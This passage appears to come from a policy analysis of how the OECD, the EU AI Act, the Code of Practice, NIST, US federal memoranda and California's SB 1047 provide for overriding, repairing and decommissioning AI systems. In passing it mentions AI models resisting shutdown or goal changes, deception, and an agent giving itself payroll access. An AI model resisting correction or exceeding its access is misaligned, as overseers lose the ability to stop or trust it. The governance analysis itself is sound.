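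The table below compares the main passages with the three verbs of the override clause. Here, a temporary suspension counts as an override and a permanent one as decommissioning.

| Passage in the guidance | Override | Repair | Decommission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: processes for upgrading and phasing out systems | no | yes | yes |
| Step 3: monitoring, including "appeal and override" | yes | partly, through recovery and change management | yes |
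| Step 3: superseding, disengaging or deactivating a failing system | yes | no | possibly |
| Step 3: response plan before deployment | not named | not named | not named |
| Step 3: updating and fine-tuning after deployment | no | yes | no |
| Step 3: ceasing deployment in the face of severe harm | yes | no | no |
| Step 3: box on suspension | yes | yes | yes |
| Step 6: ending the system as a remedy | no | no | yes |

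The guidance therefore covers overriding, repairing and decommissioning, but none of the passages on them cites Principle 1.4. The OECD refers instead to the AI Principles as a whole, and defines trustworthy AI as systems that embody the Principles "updated in 2024". The OECD glossary, which compares the terms used in several frameworks, has no entry for override, repair, suspension or decommissioning.

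The phrase about superseding, disengaging or deactivating a system probably comes from the US NIST framework of 2023, which has similar wording and which the OECD lists among the related frameworks at the start of step 3.

### How long it takes to notice

A company can stop a fault only after a person or a system has noticed it. In a hypothetical example, an AI agent makes 40 payments a minute to a company's suppliers, and a fault causes 2 percent of them to go to the wrong account or be for the wrong amount. That is an average of 0.8 wrong payments a minute.

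If staff need 30 minutes to notice the fault and another 5 to stop the agent, it runs for 35 minutes, makes 1,400 payments and gets 28 of them wrong. If they notice within 5 minutes and again take 5 to stop it, the agent runs for 10 minutes and makes 8 wrong payments. The number of wrong payments is the error rate per minute multiplied by the sum of the two delays:

wrong payments = 0.8 × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop)

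Wrong payments accumulate at the same rate throughout, but most of the delay comes before staff notice the problem. If staff still needed half an hour to notice, an off-switch that worked instantly would reduce the number of wrong payments only from 28 to 24, so an override is of little use without quick detection.

Detecting a fault faster takes more work. Suppose staff can find the fault only by checking random payments as they go out. With an error rate of 2 percent, they will check 50 payments on average to find a wrong one. If they check one payment in 24, that takes 30 minutes. To find one in 5 minutes, they would have to check one in four, or ten payments a minute, which is six times the work. Few companies would pay people to do that all day. An automatic alarm, such as one that compares each payment with the invoice, would be cheaper, but somebody has to think of it before the agent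 starts work.

Staff also need to know what counts as a fault. If the agent has always made a few mistakes, one wrong payment is no reason to shut it down. The override clause does not cover this, but elsewhere the OECD recommends that companies set risk-tolerance thresholds, monitor performance against agreed measures, watch for "drift" (a gradual change in a system's data or results) and give users and others a way to report problems. Outside reports matter here because an unpaid supplier may notice a mistake before anyone at the company does.

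### People who depend on the system

Stopping the payments agent also does harm. If the company keeps it off for two hours while engineers look for the fault, 4,800 payments do not go out, and only about 96 of them would have been wrong. For a small supplier waiting for money to pay its staff, a late payment may be worse than a slightly wrong one.

The OECD advises in general terms that companies choosing a mitigation should consider weighing it against the risks it might create and the benefits of the system. They should have contingency plans for failures, and processes for decommissioning systems safely and "in a manner that does not increase risks". When an activity is difficult to stop, as with government services or long-term contracts, a company should draw up a step-by-step plan for ending it and may benefit from publicly explaining the delay.

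The guidance gives users little practical help. It contains no advice on how much warning customers should get before a suspension, whether essential users such as hospitals should keep access for longer, or who should pay for a replacement. A good contingency plan would cover all of these. In the payments example, it might mean that staff can still send urgent payments by hand. But if the supplier of an AI model and its customers each assume that the other has a fallback, there may be none when the model is suspended.

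Step 6 of the guidance is clearer about people who have already been harmed. A company that caused or contributed to the harm should try to restore them to the position they would have been in without it. For the 8 or 28 wrong payments, this would mean correcting the payments and perhaps compensating suppliers for any costs. The OECD's list of possible remedies includes ending the system altogether, as a guarantee that the harm will not happen again. Those affected can therefore ask for decommissioning as a remedy after the danger has passed, a purpose the override clause doesn't mention.

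### What critics, unions and business wanted

OECD Watch, an international network of civil society groups that follows how companies apply OECD standards, called the guidance disappointing but useful. It had campaigned for two years with trade unions and other groups for the strongest possible text. Its main complaint is that the OECD does not list, or illustrate in detail, the many kinds of harm AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment and competition. It also criticises the OECD for not mentioning that repressive governments may misuse AI, and for only hinting at the gaps in other AI laws and standards. But it welcomes the six-step method, the wide range of companies covered and the emphasis on consulting the people affected.

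The OECD had explained in the guidance why it left out such a list. It took a "risk-agnostic approach" so that the text would not become outdated, and expected each company to identify its own priorities. This is a fair argument about a technology that changes every few months, but it has a drawback for suspension, because a company that decides for itself which harms matter also decides which are severe enough to make it stop.

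The complaint about governments is only partly right. The OECD does tell companies to avoid contributing to the use of AI to repress peaceful protest, and to consider staying out of places where they cannot respect human rights, but it does not single out governments as a group of users with their own risks. None of OECD Watch's published criticisms concerns the advice on suspension, perhaps because campaigners were satisfied with it or had more pressing concerns.

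Business at OECD (BIAC) and the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), which represent business and organised labour at the OECD, also commented on drafts. The OECD thanks both in the foreword but does not record what either asked for. The text includes provisions that each would be expected to want. Workers and their unions appear at almost every step, and companies should consult them when AI makes decisions about how the business runs. For business, the text protects commercial secrets and describes due diligence as "not a standard of perfection". The effort expected is also proportionate to a company's size and resources, which would excuse a small firm from the elaborate response team described above.

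### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Under step 5, companies should tell the public how they respond to and recover from serious incidents. The OECD already runs a channel where AI developers can publish this kind of information under the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organisations Developing Advanced AI Systems, a voluntary code of 11 actions that came out of Japan's G7 presidency in 2023. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring how companies apply the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024).

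The OECD launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that had committed to taking part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven were Japanese, among them Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank. The first round produced 25 reports, which the companies wrote voluntarily about themselves. Companies with good procedures have more reason to submit a report.

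The questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* are based on the code's 11 actions and cover areas such as risk management, risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analyses the first reports and groups its findings under similar headings, with others for transparency, governance, content authentication and safety research. None of these headings is specifically for rollback, shutdown or retirement. A company could use its answers on risk management or incident reporting to describe how it withdraws a model, but readers would have no single heading under which to compare companies on this.

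The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes the framework as building on the OECD AI Principles, but the Principles did not yet contain the override clause when the code appeared in 2023. The 2026 guidance lists five of the code's 11 actions as related to step 3, which covers suspension.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 at an event in Paris during a G7 ministerial meeting. The OECD (2026) aimed it particularly at small and medium-sized enterprises, and opened it to organisations that deploy or provide advanced AI as well as those that develop it. Including deployers matters for overriding a system because the business that runs an AI agent is often better placed to notice a fault and stop the agent than the company that trained the model. Reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 will feed into the OECD's next review. They would be most useful if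 they stated how long the company takes to notice a fault, how long it takes to stop the system, and when it last tried to stop it.

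## Europe: the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

The European Union's AI Act legally requires much of what the override clause recommends, and enforces it with fines. The Act was not based on the clause, and its main duties on stopping and correcting AI systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as programs that sort job applicants or decide on loans, and systems that serve as safety components in products like medical devices. Most of these duties fall on providers, the companies that develop a system and sell it under their own name. Deployers, such as a hospital or bank that uses the system, have fewer. The OECD's override clause covers every AI system, even a chess program, but is not legally binding.

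### Stopping a high-risk system

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, corresponds to "override" in the OECD Principles. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

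Disregarding an output, reversing it and stopping the system are useful in different situations. If a bank's program rejects a creditworthy applicant, a loan officer can approve the loan herself while the program continues to process other applications. If the program starts rejecting everyone, she needs to stop it. If she discovers a mistaken rejection a week later, she needs to be able to reverse it.

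The OECD override clause applies only when a system risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has no such condition. It requires that overseers be able to overrule the system "in any particular situation", so no one has to settle whose wishes make a behaviour "undesired". A loan officer, for example, can overrule the program without first proving that it has misbehaved.

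Article 14 also contains loose qualifiers. Overseers get these powers "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a program which ranks applicants once a month needs no stop button. Providers must build oversight measures into a system only "when technically feasible", but a provider that relies on this exception must still identify measures that the deployer can carry out.

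The "safe state" resembles the OECD's word "safely", but it describes the condition of the machine. A program that schedules surgery might halt without corrupting any data and still leave a hospital with no list of patients for the next morning.

Article 14 gives people the means to stop a system, but the duty to stop it is in Article 26. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Together, these articles go further than the OECD override clause, which contains no duty to act.

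### Whether people use the button

Critics of stop-button requirements doubt that overseers will use the button in time, because people may react too slowly or trust the machine too much.

An accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 supports the critics on both points. An Uber test car driving itself hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. The safety driver could have braked at any moment, but she had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact, but the system was not designed to alert the driver. They blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when automation usually works.

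The accident shows that a person whose main job is to supervise a machine, with the brake under her foot, may still not intervene. A single accident cannot show how often overseers fail, and crashes that attentive drivers prevented rarely make the news. Prosecutors later charged the driver and not the company, which raises the further worry that a human overseer may serve mainly as somebody to blame.

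Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Awareness seems a weak remedy, since a safety driver in an experimental car presumably knows that the car can make mistakes and may still rely on it too heavily.

The Act has a stronger safeguard for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each of them would miss a false match one time in five. If they work independently, both will miss it only one time in 25, but if the second follows the first, the rate stays at one in five, so most of the benefit depends on the checks being independent. EU or national law can waive the requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if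 legislators consider it disproportionate, although a false match in those fields can lead to detention.

Speed is a serious objection to requiring a stop button in a car or a trading program, but many faults develop slowly. A hiring program that marks down applicants from one district does its damage over weeks, so a person who notices the pattern has plenty of time to stop it if the program has a stop button. Article 14 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks and autonomy. In a fast system, a button that nobody could reach in time would be hard to describe as effective oversight, so the provider would also need automatic limits or alarms. Speed is therefore a better argument against relying on a button alone than against requiring one.

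### Correcting and recalling a system

Article 20 is the provision relevant to repair and decommissioning. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". The provider must also inform the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers.

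Bringing a system into conformity is repair. In EU product law, withdrawal means only stopping further supply. If the firm that supplies a council's home-care program withdrew it, other councils could no longer buy it, but the first council could keep running its copy. A recall gets the system back from deployers or takes it out of service, so it is the closest equivalent of decommissioning. Disabling could be temporary or permanent.

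The duty in Article 20 to correct a system depends on non-compliance, whereas the override clause depends on harm or unwanted behaviour. For example, a program might rank emergency patients accurately overall but keep putting people with one rare illness at the end of the queue. If the program meets all the Act's requirements, Article 20 doesn't oblige its provider to repair it. If it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Under Article 82, the authorities can then order corrective measures even though the program complies, but the Act doesn't require a repair until they do.

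Article 20 is stricter about timing than the override clause, requiring action "immediately" rather than "as needed". It is weaker on safety, because it does not require the provider to ensure that people who depend on a system can manage without it.

A provider that breaches either article risks the same fine, because Article 16 lists both the oversight requirements and corrective action among providers' duties. According to Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*, an unofficial copy of the penalties provision, the maximum fine for breaching those duties is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, it is whichever is lower. The 2026 amendments extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. For one with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum falls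 from €15 million to €3 million.

The table compares these duties with the Commission's power over AI models under Article 93.

| Provision | Remedy | Party bound | Trigger | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | override | provider, by design | none; overseers may act in any situation | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Article 20 | repair, decommission | provider | reason to consider the system in breach of the Act | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
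| Article 93 | repair, decommission | provider of a general-purpose model | a request from the Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

### The Commission's power over models

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules, which the European Commission enforces itself. According to its *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

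The Commission can request that a risk be reduced only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. For withdrawal or recall, the text requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", a condition that applies to all such requests. The looser wording seems odd for the more drastic step, but the Commission would probably want an evaluation first anyway, because the EU's Court of Justice can cancel any fine that follows.

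According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before deciding on a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company.

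The Commission may also begin with a "structured dialogue", in which a provider whose model poses systemic risk can offer to fix the problem. If the Commission accepts the offer, it can make it binding and close the matter, so repair is likely to be tried before recall. A recall would also do little about copies that people have already downloaded, for the reason participants at Bletchley gave.

In July 2026 the EU added a similar power over some AI systems. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office supervises systems built by the same company or group that developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its model. There are exceptions for products, critical infrastructure and some other fields. The AI Office can withdraw or recall such a system, and it can impose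 daily payments of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its orders. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is up to about €2.7 million a day. Because the total grows each day the company refuses to comply, it might be less willing to keep a profitable product running than if it faced a one-off fine.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, provides a method. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who chaired the drafting described the Code as voluntary and gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of a model the chapter was meant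 to cover.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A company that signs must therefore assess loss of control even if it thinks the idea is far-fetched.

The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. These three abilities correspond closely to overriding, repairing and decommissioning. The possible causes it lists include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, and resistance to goal changes, which is the opposite of corrigibility.

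A signatory has to deal with the risk in several steps:

1. Write scenarios of how people might lose control of the model.
2. Collect evidence, test the model, and estimate the risk.
3. Compare the result with criteria that the company has set in advance, including tiers of risk.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, add safeguards and assess the model again from the beginning.

While the risk remains unacceptable, the company should hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. It also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. According to BCLP, a law firm, signatories must give the AI Office a report on these risks and safeguards before they put a model on the market. They must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

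The timing of the assessment matters because a company could lose control of a model before releasing it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the full process as one providers should follow for each major decision, including a large training run. The Code itself is less demanding. It requires the full assessment at least before a model goes on the market and again when certain conditions arise, with lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout development. How early a company would notice a model resisting correction during training therefore depends on the trigger points it chooses.

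Companies also choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, although they must justify them and give the AI Office their full, unredacted frameworks. Two signatories could therefore get similar test results from similar models and reach opposite conclusions. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* lists the Code among the texts that use the term "loss of control", and argues that policymakers still lack a shared, usable understanding of it. The Code's definition answers part of this complaint, but it does not establish how unreliable a shutdown must become before a company should worry.

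A company that refuses to sign the Code may meet its obligations under the Act in another way. Signing does not prove compliance, but the Commission must take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

### Which came first

The text of the original AI Act predates the override clause, so nothing in it can count as uptake of the clause. The Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, already contained the powers to disregard, override or reverse an output, the stop button, and the duty to correct, withdraw or recall. Negotiators added the rules on general-purpose models before they reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the European Parliament voted for the Act on 13 March 2024. OECD ministers adopted the clause seven weeks later.

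The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is officially dated 13 June 2024, and the EU published it on 12 July. The OECD had already described the Act, in its report of 24 April, as being in the latest stages of the legislative process.

The Act adopted the OECD's definition of an "AI system" with small changes, but that definition comes from the November 2023 revision, so adopting it does not count as adopting the override clause.

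The Act may have influenced the OECD, since the Act's stop-button provision was already three years old when the OECD revised its text. However, the OECD did not mention the Act when it gave its reason for the clause.

The EU and the OECD both seem to have taken the worry about loss of control from the discussions around Bletchley, then written their responses separately. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the only one of the European texts that came out well after the OECD's 2024 revision, and its wording is close to the OECD's "override, repair and decommission". But for the duty to identify risks, the Code cites Article 55 and recital 110 of the AI Act, and that recital repeats almost word for word the Bletchley phrase about unintended issues of control and alignment with human intent.

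### When the duties apply

The stop-button duty does not yet apply. Articles 14 and 20 were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed this to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The European Union blamed delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance costlier than expected.

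Systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers whole product lines, so a company that sells one unit of a medical scanner before the deadline can go on selling the same model afterwards without new obligations. This can discourage repair, because a provider that redesigns a faulty system may have to meet the full requirements, which it would avoid by leaving the fault alone. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

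The Omnibus moved machinery out of the main regime and directed the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements, including those on human oversight, to the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. Those rules, rather than the main regime, would then require a factory robot to have oversight functions.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2026. Two days earlier, it published *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which lets companies that build on a model complain if they think its provider has broken the rules. A firm could use it if its supplier refuses to correct a dangerous fault. Outsiders may struggle to tell how often the Commission acts, because Article 93 does not require it to publish its requests and companies may settle matters during the dialogue. The AI Office does have to publish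 its non-compliance decisions about AI systems, but it cannot base them on Article 14 until December 2027. Until then, an order to withdraw a chatbot would need another ground, such as a prohibited practice.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Unlike the Recommendation, the convention is a treaty and binds the states that ratify it. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to take effect. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel were among the first to sign, but signing alone does not bind them to carry it out.

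Parties to the Council of Europe convention must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, these include testing a system before its first use and again after significant changes. The convention does not mention overriding a system or equipping it with a stop function. A government could meet the duty to mitigate risks by requiring such mechanisms, or by other means.

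The convention comes closest to decommissioning in its provision on bans. Each party must assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government might conclude that schools should not use software that claims to read pupils' emotions. Schools would then have to remove all such software, including systems that worked as designed. The override clause, by contrast, concerns individual systems that go wrong or threaten undue harm. The convention requires only an assessment, so a government that considered a ban and decided against it would have complied.

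The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party may either apply the treaty's obligations or choose other suitable measures. Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security. The treaty relies on parties reporting to one another, rather than on fines like those in the AI Act.

Negotiators finished the convention's text in March 2024, before the OECD adopted the override clause, so the convention's passage on bans cannot have come from that clause.

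## The United States: federal guidance and California's rejected shutdown duty

Before the OECD adopted the override clause, the US government had set rules for ending its own use of faulty AI systems and published voluntary guidance on the subject for everyone else. Private developers have never had a comparable general duty. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have created one, but the governor vetoed it.

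### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework lists outcomes that organisations should aim for, under four headings: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A companion Playbook suggests ways to achieve each outcome. Both are voluntary, and organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. NIST is now updating the framework.

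Two of the outcomes deal directly with stopping a system. GOVERN 1.7, in NIST's *Govern*, covers procedures for decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely, without increasing risks or making the organisation less trustworthy. MANAGE 2.4, in NIST's *Manage*, covers mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. The table compares these outcomes and some related passages with the wording of the override clause.

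| OECD clause | Closest NIST wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| mechanisms should be in place | mechanisms are in place and applied, with responsibilities assigned and understood | NIST also expects people to know their roles |
| as appropriate | no equivalent in either outcome | the whole NIST framework is voluntary |
| risk causing undue harm | not in MANAGE 2.4; the Playbook mentions risks above the organisation's tolerance | each organisation sets its own threshold |
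| exhibit undesired behaviour | performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use | NIST names something to compare the behaviour with |
| overridden | superseded or disengaged; "appeal and override" in MANAGE 4.1 | little |
| repaired | not in either outcome; the Playbook mentions redeploying updated components | NIST gives repair less prominence |
| decommissioned safely | deactivated (MANAGE 2.4); decommissioned safely (GOVERN 1.7) | NIST gives more detail |
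| as needed | thresholds for deactivation, in the Playbook | NIST suggests deciding in advance |

"Intended use" is easier to apply than "undesired behaviour", because an organisation can look up what it bought or built a system to do. The earlier AI agent that gave itself access to the payroll clearly departed from its intended use. But the phrase doesn't cover systems that do harm by working as intended. The landlords' program that raises rents by keeping flats empty is one example, so MANAGE 2.4 doesn't apply to it, though the override clause does if the harm is undue.

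The Playbook partly fills this gap by listing when an organisation may need to bypass or deactivate a system: the system has reached the end of its life, its risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance, the organisation cannot reduce the risk, the available measures would still fall short of the law or accepted standards, or a new danger is approaching too fast for anyone to deal with it. This list is more useful to a manager than "as needed", although an organisation with a high tolerance for risk could follow it and rarely stop a system.

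NIST also suggests that organisations keep backup systems, investigate the root cause whenever they deactivate a system, and set criteria for restarting it. It says they should decommission third-party systems and pre-trained models that exceed their risk tolerance. Under this advice, a firm is still responsible for dealing with a dangerous system that someone else made.

NIST points out, as the OECD clause does not, that deleting a decommissioned model can be a mistake, because regulators, courts or security investigators may need it later. For example, if a hospital's triage program has misjudged patients and their families sue, the program is evidence. NIST therefore suggests storing retired models for a set period, along with whatever is needed to understand or run them, including old passwords.

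Retiring a system may also leave its harm in place. NIST's references include *The Algorithmic Imprint*, a 2022 paper by Upol Ehsan and colleagues about the algorithm that set A-level grades in 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The authorities dropped the algorithm after protests, but Ehsan and colleagues found that this did not undo its effects on students, teachers and parents. For that reason, NIST suggests that organisations track what happens to people after a system is retired.

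### Whether the OECD copied NIST

No published OECD document shows that the override clause was modelled on the NIST framework. The OECD knew the framework, since its 2024 report to the Council cites it on the phases of an AI system's lifecycle and on privacy, but the report cites only the AI Safety Summit when it proposes the clause.

The wording doesn't settle the matter either. The clause has none of the three verbs in MANAGE 2.4. "Decommission" and "override" appear elsewhere in the framework, but both were common IT terms long before 2023. The United States adheres to the Recommendation and took part in revising it, so its officials could plausibly have suggested language from their own framework, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

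NIST's three verbs are older than its framework and probably come from *Executive Order 13960*, which Donald Trump signed in December 2020. The order directed federal agencies to maintain mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI applications that performed inconsistently with their intended use or with the order itself.

### Federal agencies

The 2020 order also required agencies to list the AI they used. Within 120 days of completing its list, an agency had to plan to bring each non-compliant application into line with the order or retire it. Agencies only had to "strive" to carry out these plans within a further 180 days, as far as their resources allowed. The order excluded defence and intelligence.

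On 28 March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, introduced a stricter rule in memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It applied to AI that affects people's safety or rights, and gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt a set of minimum practices or stop using the AI until they had. The practices included assessing the system's likely effects, testing it under realistic conditions, having it reviewed by someone who had not helped to develop it, and monitoring it continuously afterwards.

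M-24-10 covered all three remedies in the OECD clause. When monitoring revealed a new risk, an agency had to reduce it, for example by updating the system (repair) or by requiring more human intervention (override). If the risk was still unacceptable, the agency had to stop using the system "as soon as is practicable". A footnote made agencies responsible for working out how to decommission existing systems safely, without seriously disrupting essential government functions. OMB issued the memorandum five weeks before ministers adopted the OECD clause, so it cannot be an example of a government implementing the clause.

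In its response to public comments, OMB (2024) noted that one commenter doubted its legal authority to make agencies stop using non-compliant AI, but OMB kept the requirement.

Two exceptions made the rule less strict. An agency could ask OMB for one extension of up to a year. Its chief AI officer could also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Suppose an agency uses a program to sort benefit claims and has cut the staff who used to do it by hand. If the program fails its tests, the agency should stop using it, but stopping might leave thousands of people without payments, so the officer would have a reasonable case for a waiver. The more an agency depends on a faulty system, the easier it is to justify keeping it. If the agency had maintained a fallback from the start,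 it could have stopped using the program without interrupting payments.

After Trump returned to office, his administration replaced the memorandum but kept the duty to stop using noncompliant AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, came out on 3 April 2025 and is mostly about adopting AI faster. It combines the two older categories into "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies had 365 days, until early April 2026, to document that such systems met the minimum practices. If a system does not meet them, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

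The new memorandum, M-25-21, is looser in other places. It exempts small, short pilot programmes if the chief AI officer certifies them. M-24-10 required a fail-safe, a built-in way of limiting harm, wherever people could not intervene immediately in a significant decision, but the new memorandum requires one only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices".

M-25-21 came after the OECD clause, but it is poor evidence that the United States took up the clause. OMB presents the memorandum as carrying out American laws and executive orders, including the 2020 order, and its provision on stopping AI closely follows the one in M-24-10. Two administrations with very different views on AI regulation included such a provision, which suggests it is not especially controversial, at least when it applies only to the government's own systems. Neither memorandum covers national security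 systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

### What agencies have disclosed

It is hard to tell whether the rules have led agencies to stop using any AI systems, because there seems to be no government-wide count of systems that agencies shut down for failing the minimum practices. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*, agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI by the end of 2024, over twice as many as before President Biden's 2023 order on AI, but that figure covers AI of every kind, most of it probably harmless.

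The reporting rules help to explain the gap. Both memoranda require agencies to publish summaries of their waivers and of their decisions that a system presumed to be risky is not. The sections on minimum practices do not require agencies to announce that a system failed and had to be discontinued. An agency must document its compliance and be ready to report it to OMB, but outsiders may not see those records. The public can therefore find out more easily when an agency keeps a non-compliant system than when it switches one off.

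At least some agencies planned for retiring their AI systems. The government's personnel office committed to reviewing each AI product in production annually until it decommissioned the product (OPM, 2024). Such a plan doesn't show how often reviews lead to withdrawal.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to developers of "covered models", essentially those that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train. No model on the market in early 2024 was publicly known to be that large, but companies expected to build such models soon. Wiener wanted to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon attack that kills many people or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes at least $500 million of damage.

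The bill required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant halting three things:

1. the training of the model
2. the operation of the model, where the developer controlled it
3. the operation of every modified version that the developer controlled.

The developer needed this shutdown capability before it started training, which is earlier than most of the other texts require. The timing matters because a model could conceivably cause trouble inside the company long before any customer used it. The developer also had to write down the conditions under which it would shut the model down and consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. This last duty resembles the "safely" requirement in the OECD clause but covers a narrower set of consequences.

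Companies that rent out large amounts of computing power had a similar obligation. If a customer bought enough to train a covered model, the provider had to be able to shut down the resources that the customer was using to train or run models. A second party would then have been able to act if the developer was unwilling to or had lost control of its own systems.

Under the bill, a full shutdown did not include copies of a model outside the developer's control. Early drafts had alarmed people who work with open models, which anyone can download, because it seemed that developers might have to be able to disable every copy. Wiener amended the bill to make clear that they did not. The change was unavoidable, but as a result the shutdown duty offered the least protection against open models, which are the hardest to stop.

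The "kill switch", as opponents called it, still drew heavy criticism. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on models if they feared that someone could delete them. This seems wrong about downloaded copies, given the final bill's definition of a full shutdown. Her argument is stronger for models that customers reach over the internet, because a full shutdown would stop every business that relied on the developer's service at once, and the bill would have protected those businesses only so far as critical infrastructure was involved. But developers could already switch off their services whenever they liked, and SB 1047 would have required them to plan for doing so.

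Other critics were more concerned about the rest of the bill than about shutdown. OpenAI argued that the federal government, not individual states, should regulate the safety of the most advanced models. Many investors and start-ups objected to the legal risk of releasing a model that other people might misuse. The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue developers. A first violation that led to serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and repeat violations up to 30 percent.

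Supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers most responsible for modern AI, who regarded the bill as a minimum. Anthropic, which had criticised an earlier version, concluded in August that the benefits of the amended one probably outweighed the costs. A large company may run copies of a model in many data centres, for many teams, with no single person entitled to stop them all. The shutdown duty would have helped developers discover this while planning rather than during an emergency. It would have helped less against a model that actively resisted being shut down, because the bill did not specify how a developer should demonstrate that its method would work.

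Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give people a "false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards even to basic uses of a large system, without regard to whether a model was used in a risky setting or for important decisions. He agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols and did not specifically criticise the shutdown duty.

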